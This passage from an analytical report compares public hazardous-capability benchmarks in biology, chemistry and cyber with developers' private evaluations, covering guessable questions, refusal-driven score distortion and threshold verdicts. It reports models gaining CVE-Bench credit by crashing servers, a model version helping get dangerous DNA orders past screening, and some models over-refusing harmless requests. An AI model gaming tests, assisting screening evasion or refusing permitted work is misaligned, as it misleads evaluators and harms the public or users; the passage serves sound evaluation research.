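| Strongly filtered data | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The ordinary model scores almost ten points lower on the cleaned questions. After the standard correction for guessing, the drop is from about 37% to 24%, or roughly a third of the model's apparent knowledge.

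However, the cleaned score may slightly understate what models know. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points, much more than on the others. If models were answering those questions only by noticing length or style, the filtering should have made little difference. Some of the 405 questions probably have only one option that is a true statement, which a model with real knowledge can recognise without reading the question. Removing these questions discards some evidence of knowledge along with the guesses.

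The effect is also smaller for strong models. One that got all 405 guessable questions right and 80% of the others would score 86% overall, only six points above its score on the cleaned set. Guessable questions therefore can't account for most of a leading model's high score. They matter more when an outsider wants to check a developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full test, which suggests that it kept a good deal of that knowledge. But the filtered models did no better than chance on a stricter version, in which O'Brien and colleagues had models rate each answer without seeing the others.

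Some evaluators shuffle the answer options, which helps only a little. Google shuffled them across 100 runs of WMDP and LAB-Bench, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), so that a model couldn't gain by favouring a particular letter. But a model can still gain by picking the longest answer. The analysis by O'Brien and colleagues covers only biology, so the size of this effect on WMDP chemistry is unknown. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is less exposed to such guessing because its scoring is all-or-nothing.

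### What refusals hide

Evaluators often mark a refusal as a wrong answer. Reflection AI did this on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests without counting the refusals. It did count them on World-Class Biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Excluding the refused questions raised Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth place to sixth. A few refusals could also have changed the ranking on the pathogen test, where Beam led with 61% and three models had exactly 60%. If one of those three had refused 2% of the questions, its score on the rest would have been above Beam's 61%.

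Refusal rates vary widely between models. SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gave 52 models 398 hazardous requests that they should refuse and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous requests, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Some models also refuse harmless requests, especially those close to a dangerous subject. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

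Like SOSBench, BioTIER doesn't measure knowledge, because it counts any substantive response as an answer, even a wrong one. In a separate comparison of 12 models, Jin and colleagues found that some with similar hazardous knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted requests for it. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a model's knowledge from its refusals, or the reverse.

The same model can also behave differently from month to month. Marshall and colleagues tested most of the models in the spring of 2026 and retested four of them on 2 July.

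| Model | Hazardous requests refused, first run | Hazardous requests refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

At first, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, nearly all came from a filter in Google's service, which suggests that Google had added a safeguard around the model without necessarily changing the model.

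Changes in how often a model refuses questions can look like changes in ability. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless requests on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. If a model that could answer 60% of a biology test correctly responded to the questions at those two rates, its score would rise from about 22% to 34% in a week without the model learning anything. An outsider who tests a closed model through the developer's service should therefore record the date and repeat the test before reporting a trend.

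Refusal rates also depend on who measures them. Reflection AI used the same March 2026 set of requests and found that gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of the hazardous ones, 14 percentage points more than in SecureBio's test. The model's weights are fixed, so the difference must come from the procedure. The two organisations used different panels of AI models to decide what counted as a refusal, and Reflection AI's panel included gpt-oss-120b itself. Two newer open-weight models refused more than gpt-oss-120b under Reflection AI's procedure, Beam at 64.6% and Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1%.

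Anyone with enough skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Outsiders assessing what such a model could do for an attacker should therefore use a capability score that refusals haven't lowered, and treat the refusal rate as a separate measure of the model as released. Counting refusals as wrong answers in a capability score is a different error from deliberately including them in a risk index, because readers of a capability score have no reason to expect them there. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state how many samples refusals affected, which would at least let readers correct the score.

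An evaluator also cannot assume that the distortions cancel out. If the model whose true score of 60% became 70% through contamination also refused 15% of the questions, it would score 59.5%, close to its true score. If its developer then loosened the safeguards, or somebody removed them, the score would rise to 70% and the model would appear to have improved.

### Open or restricted questions

Restricting access to a test protects it from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. WMDP, VCT and the tests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, handle this tradeoff differently.

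| | WMDP | VCT | Gray Swan's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the questions | Anyone | Developers and others to whom SecureBio gives access | Gray Swan keeps them private |
| Exposure to contamination | High | Lower | Lowest |
| What the public can check | Questions, answers and scores | Method and published scores | Method and published scores |
| What it measures in biology | Knowledge | Practical troubleshooting | How well safeguards hold |

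Because Li and colleagues made WMDP public, O'Brien and colleagues could discover that a third of its biology questions were guessable, and other researchers can use their cleaned version. If VCT had a similar flaw, or an unusual number of faulty answer keys, most outsiders could not find out. To make WMDP public, however, Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive material.

VCT's restrictions make a high score more credible, but they don't guarantee that the questions stay secret. Developers who run the test themselves have the questions, and outsiders have to trust them not to train on those questions. Testing a closed model through its developer's service also sends the questions to the developer. Evaluators can test open-weight models on their own machines without sharing the questions with anyone.

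Gray Swan writes and runs its own tests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes its methods, results and a log of changes. Outsiders have to trust its grading because they can't rerun the tests. Reflection AI used Gray Swan's data in safety training for its model Beam and had Gray Swan test the model before release. There is no evidence that the training data resembled the test items, but only people with access to both could check.

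Gray Swan's biology and chemistry results show how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards, so they also can't replace a knowledge test, however well the company protects the questions. For an open-weight model, they have the same limitation as a refusal rate.

Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a badly designed test either. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, includes some private tasks. In at least 4.8% of the recorded attempts, models got credit by crashing the target server without using the intended flaw. That is 16 times the rate at which models got correct solutions through lookups on Cybench, whose puzzles and solutions are public.

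Restricted questions are probably the better choice when an evaluator wants to rely on a high score for knowledge of a dangerous subject. Public questions work well for ruling out danger if the evaluator deals with refusals. Test developers can get some of the benefits of both by publishing only a representative sample, as CAISI suggests for the records of evaluations. Even a small sample can reveal that a test has many guessable questions. If only 100 randomly chosen biology questions from WMDP had been published, other researchers would have expected to find about 32, give or take nine, that models could guess from the options.

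## How public results compare with developers' private evaluations

Developers usually have evidence that outsiders lack, such as results from tests they wrote themselves and the opinions of specialists who have used the model with its safeguards off. If this evidence nearly always agrees with the public test results, an outsider with only public scores misses little. Checking this requires a model that has been given both kinds of test and a developer willing to publish both sets of scores. Meta and OpenAI provide the best cases, because each ran its own biology tests on competitors' open-weight models as well as its own.

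### Meta's own biology questions

Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small open-weight model that Meta built for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares it with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The comparison includes private evaluation scores for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, neither of which has a threshold determination.

Meta wrote two of the biology tests with outside experts. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, the experts listed the laboratory work that each phase of a biological attack would require, then substituted less dangerous organisms with similar properties. Its 300 questions are about tacit knowledge and failed experiments. The BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on protocols for 15 low-risk organisms, and a typical task is to find a missing step. Both tests are closer to a real threat than WMDP or BioLP-bench,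 because Meta and the experts started with dangerous organisms and what an attacker would have to do with them.

All the scores below are percentages. Meta used the 101 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) that need no image.

| Test | Who can see the questions | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | CWM | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Anyone | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 78.1 | Not given |
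| WMDP chemistry | Anyone | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 64.6 | Not given |
| BioLP-bench | Anyone | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 17.7 | Not given |
| VCT | Restricted | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 23.8 | 22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Restricted | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.2 | 31 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Restricted | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 32.7 | 33 |
| BioKnowledge, one right answer | Meta | 71.8 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 69.5 | Not given |
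| BioKnowledge, several right answers | Meta | 40.7 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 28.7 | Not given |
| BioProtocol | Meta | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 43.6 | Not given |

One way to compare the rankings is to take the models two at a time. Two tests agree on a pair if they put the same model ahead. Four models make six pairs, so two unrelated tests would agree on about three.

| Test | Pairs in the same order as on BioKnowledge | Pairs in the same order as on BioProtocol |
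|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| WMDP chemistry | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| BioLP-bench | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Each of SecureBio's three tests | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The four models rank in the same order on SecureBio's tests as on both parts of the BioKnowledge Proxy. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match only one time in 24, so the agreement is probably not luck. It also makes sense, because all these tests cover practical laboratory knowledge.

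The BioProtocol Proxy is harder to predict, even from BioLP-bench, which should be the best guide because both tests are about laboratory protocols. Qwen3-Coder came last on BioLP-bench and first on BioProtocol. The format may be part of the reason, since models write their own answers on BioLP-bench but pick from a list on BioProtocol. Meta's two private tests also order two of the six pairs differently, so outsiders are not missing a single private result.

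Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The BioProtocol scores have margins of error of almost five points, and the top three models are within five points of each other. WMDP biology separates CWM from the others much more clearly, mainly because it has 1,273 questions. A private test's questions may be more relevant than a public test's, but it may still rank models less reliably because it is shorter.

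The private scores also don't resolve one disagreement between the other tests. Llama 4 and gpt-oss are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss leads by 13 points on VCT. On the BioKnowledge Proxy, gpt-oss leads by about five points on one part and less than two on the other. It refused 3% to 4% of those questions, and correcting for this would widen its lead on the single-answer part to nearly eight points.

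Meta rated CWM's risk as "moderate" because the model performed at or below the level of models that anyone could already download. The public tests alone would have led to the same rating, since CWM came last on both parts of WMDP and second on BioLP-bench, well behind gpt-oss. However, almost any set of tests would have supported this rating, because Meta was checking only whether CWM was more capable than those models.

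Changing Meta's rule for judging risk would have affected the result more than changing the test questions. If Meta had used the expert baseline as its threshold for dangerous capability, the three comparison models would have exceeded it on all of SecureBio's tests, and CWM would have scored almost exactly at the threshold. Nobody can apply that rule to Meta's private tests, because Meta published no expert scores for them.

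Meta's private cybersecurity test agreed better with Cybench than with WMDP-Cyber. Llama 4 had the highest score on WMDP-Cyber (70.5%) and gpt-oss the lowest (61.4%). On Cybench, where each model had ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles, gpt-oss solved the most (11) and Llama 4 the fewest (seven). On Meta's 12 private exploitation tasks, gpt-oss also beat Llama 4, but only by two tasks to one.

### OpenAI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

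Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a version that almost never refuses and is better at biology. OpenAI compared this version with its own o3 and three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

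On long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the strengthened version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives further details of the tests and expert scores. The experts all had doctorates or comparable scientific training.

| OpenAI's test | Expert scores | Strengthened gpt-oss against its open-weight rivals | Did any model beat the experts? |
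|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | About level with Kimi K2 | All beat 63%, none beat 80% |
| ProtocolQA, free text | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three | Yes |
| TroubleshootingBench, free text | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Clearly ahead of all three | No |

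TroubleshootingBench is the most original of the four. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would go wrong if someone did a step badly. It is also the only test on which gpt-oss clearly beat its rivals. One possible reason is that the other models had been trained on more of the material behind the older tests, but a set of 52 questions can't establish that.

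SecureBio ran its own tests, including VCT, on gpt-oss for OpenAI. On average, the strengthened version scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's private tests also put gpt-oss slightly ahead of R1. SecureBio had finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI used only its own tests to compare those two models with gpt-oss. Both were competitive, and OpenAI concluded that "no single open model consistently outperforms the others".

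OpenAI found that even the strengthened gpt-oss was below its High threshold in biology, partly because it did worse than o3 on most of the company's tests and OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. But o3 had come close to the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, observed that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests used until then. The exception was ProtocolQA, which therefore seemed especially important to the verdict. OpenAI had adapted it from FutureHouse's public test by removing the answer options. An outside reviewer recommended dropping it from the thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information.

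An outsider relying on the Virology Capabilities Test would probably have judged o3 differently than OpenAI did. The model scored about twice as high as virologists, so anyone using the virologists' score as the threshold would have placed o3 above it in April 2025. OpenAI treated its next major release in this area, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July, about three months later. Whether the earlier judgment would have been a false alarm or a useful warning depends on how much ChatGPT Agent could do that o3 couldn't.

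OpenAI published no determination for the DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba models. They performed about as well as a model it had placed below High, so an outsider could reasonably have inferred that they were below High too. But OpenAI had tested them without strengthening them or giving them a web browser, and they might have scored higher if it had done both. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison underestimates these models' worst-case abilities.

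In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own models. Without hints, all of them failed all five of OpenAI's private cyber ranges. The four models in Meta's study likewise failed to take over any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a public training site. Because every model failed, the match between these results is only weak evidence that private and public tests agree.

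### When the developer's evidence is mostly public

It isn't always clear which tests count as private. This report treats VCT as public, but Meta lists it as private because the questions are restricted. Mueller and Donoughe call SecureBio's other three knowledge tests "non-public", although the scores are on SecureBio's public dashboard.

Some developers also base their verdicts largely on public tests. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives non-experts expert-level instruction that enables them to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Krishna and colleagues used three automated tests to assess Nova Premier against this threshold: WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. For cyber, Amazon used public question sets and Cybench. An outsider with access to the model could have collected nearly all the same scores.

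Nova Premier's scores could have supported a conclusion that it was either above or below the threshold. It scored far above the expert baseline on WMDP chemistry (66% against 43%) but far below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA (48% against 79%). The ProtocolQA result is more relevant to whether a novice could make a weapon, so an outsider should probably have concluded, as Amazon did, that the model was below the threshold.

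Amazon's private testing left the verdict on Nova Premier unchanged, but the model appears closer to the threshold than its ProtocolQA score suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, asked the model 120 questions about biological risk and had three specialists grade each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the specialists thought it should definitely have refused. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold.

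Amazon's Cybench result is weaker evidence of safety. Nova Premier did no better than its predecessor, and Amazon took this as a sign that the new model's greater knowledge of security had not made it better at attacks. But in at least one puzzle, a content filter stopped the model before it could finish. METR, which reviewed Amazon's separate tests of AI research ability, also found that filters were on and recommended repeating some of those tests without them.

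xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before testing its hazardous abilities, which makes the scores more useful. They came late, however. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted in July that the model was already available without a model report, and the date on xAI's model card is 20 August. Its results for biology, chemistry and cyber came from WMDP, VCT, BioLP-bench and Cybench, so outsiders could have produced much of the card while they were waiting for it.

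On BioLP-bench, Grok 4 scored 44% to 47%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. It also solved 43% of the Cybench puzzles. xAI concluded that, with safeguards added, the model presented a "low risk" of malicious use overall. Because that rating applies to the product with its safeguards, it does not establish whether the underlying model had crossed a threshold. xAI also pointed out that a high score on these tests shows greater ability to help with weapons, but not necessarily greater risk.

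Later cards still rely on familiar public tests. The biology chapter of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* covers VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench, among others. For Grok 4.6, xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, also used Biosecurity VCT and BioUseBench. This time the company also stated a finding, that the model fell below the company's thresholds.

### What private work can add

Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial is more relevant to Anthropic's threshold than a set of questions would be, but Ho and Berg found its result hard to interpret.

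Anthropic had decided that a fivefold total uplift would indicate "significant additional risk". People who had only the internet scored 25%, so people with the model would have needed to score

5 × 25% = 125%

Anthropic also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggest that this means the gain divided by the score with the model. If *C* is the score with the internet alone, a fivefold uplift gives

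(5*C* − *C*) / 5*C* = 0.8

which fits the figure but doesn't solve the problem, because the required score is still 125%. If the raw uplift instead meant a gain of 80 percentage points, participants would have needed 105%.

Anthropic published neither the marking scheme nor the highest possible score. If the maximum was 100%, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift, so no model could have reached the fivefold threshold, and falling short of it would not be evidence of safety. If scores could go higher, the threshold could be sensible. Anthropic may also have chosen the threshold before it knew how well the internet group would do, since a baseline of 20% or less would have made a fivefold gain possible.

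Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway, so the threshold did not decide the outcome. Readers could notice the problem only because Anthropic had stated a threshold for the trial. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear threshold for any of their individual biology tests.

Specialists can also look for abilities that the public tests don't cover. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to explore GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. They tried to get it to suggest new biological threats and reported that it "shows weakness" at this. An outsider who had seen the model's high VCT score might well have expected the opposite.

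The troubleshooting result is more relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, while the result on inventing threats is closer to its Critical threshold. Public tests provide little evidence about the Critical threshold, so a developer's private evaluations are hardest to replace there. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so a specialist might have got more from the model.

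Private tests don't always show whether a model is dangerous either. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for worrying uplift on this test. Much like someone reading a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), OpenAI's readers therefore have a result but no threshold for judging it.

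Early access can also help an evaluator find faults in safeguards. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one with the surrounding biology filters off but the model's own refusal training in place. SecureBio asked that version to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening, and it refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

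SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the beginning, so an outsider testing the finished product would have noticed nothing wrong. Private access offers much less of an advantage for an open-weight model, because anyone with the skill can study the model without outside filters.

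In cybersecurity, private tests can show whether a high public score is genuine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose vulnerabilities are public. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 vulnerabilities that became known more recently. Astra also did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of its lead over Sol.

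Even a perfect ExploitBench score couldn't have shown that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, because the test includes the flaw's location. In assessments led by OpenAI's experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes similar discoveries in widely used software and mobile devices. An outsider could in principle repeat this kind of work on an open-weight model, but it takes far more skill and money than running a public test.

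### Checking a private result

Outsiders cannot verify much of the evidence from developers' private evaluations. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result means extra work and delay. They trust third-party evaluations more, but third parties often work under conditions that the developer sets.

METR's review of gpt-oss shows how restrictive the conditions of outside review can be. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the company's paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR had also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, explain the reasoning behind them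 or describe how it had registered them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a model report should disclose about its biology and chemistry tests, including the number of questions, the scoring method, the safeguards in place during testing and the score of human experts. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead.

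Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, free-text version | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Private long-form questions | 8 of 22 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP, its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |
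| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |

The best of these results is only a little over half, and the best-documented tests in Google's and Anthropic's reports were public ones. Readers most need the developer's description for private tests, which they can't look up elsewhere. For example, Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions only as covering biological weapons and steps in making them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult.

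Every report completely failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated which results would have changed the conclusion. Without the last of these, readers cannot tell how close a model came to a different conclusion.

The standard can also show that a developer's version of a test is less informative than the public one. OpenAI used an early form of VCT in which only one option was correct, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them with its stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's results therefore showed no progress from o1 to o3, although SecureBio found a good deal. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

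STREAM scores are based only on the description of a test, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully. All three graders had also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The low totals are still good evidence that outsiders could not properly check these private evaluations, but not that the evaluations were wrong.

### How often the verdicts match

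The table lists the cases that have both public test results and private evaluations by the developer. The second column gives what a careful outsider might have concluded from the public tests alone.

| Model and area | Likely verdict from public tests | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CWM, biology | No more dangerous than models already available | Moderate risk, for the same reason |
| o3, biology | Over the threshold, because it far outscored virologists | Below High |
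| gpt-oss-120b, biology | Over the threshold by the same rule, or below it by comparison with o3 | Below High |
| Nova Premier, biology and chemistry | Probably below the threshold, because of weak results on protocols | Below the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Very capable, but impossible to place between High and Critical | Critical |

Public tests and developers' private evaluations agree best on how models compare with one another. Public tests correctly indicated that CWM was no stronger than its rivals, that gpt-oss was close to o3 and that Astra was well ahead of earlier models. They are much less reliable for deciding whether a model exceeds a fixed risk threshold. In the two disagreements over biology, the public tests suggested more danger than the developer found. If that pattern held generally, outsiders would tend to be too cautious, which is the safer mistake. But both disagreements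 involved closely related OpenAI models, which is far too little evidence to establish a pattern, and the developer's verdict isn't necessarily correct.

There is the least evidence for the models that outsiders most need to judge. Meta and OpenAI between them ran private biology tests on five 2025 models without a published determination: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Neither company stated whether any of them had crossed a threshold. Either company could add to the evidence with little effort by running its existing tests on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and publishing the scores without the questions.
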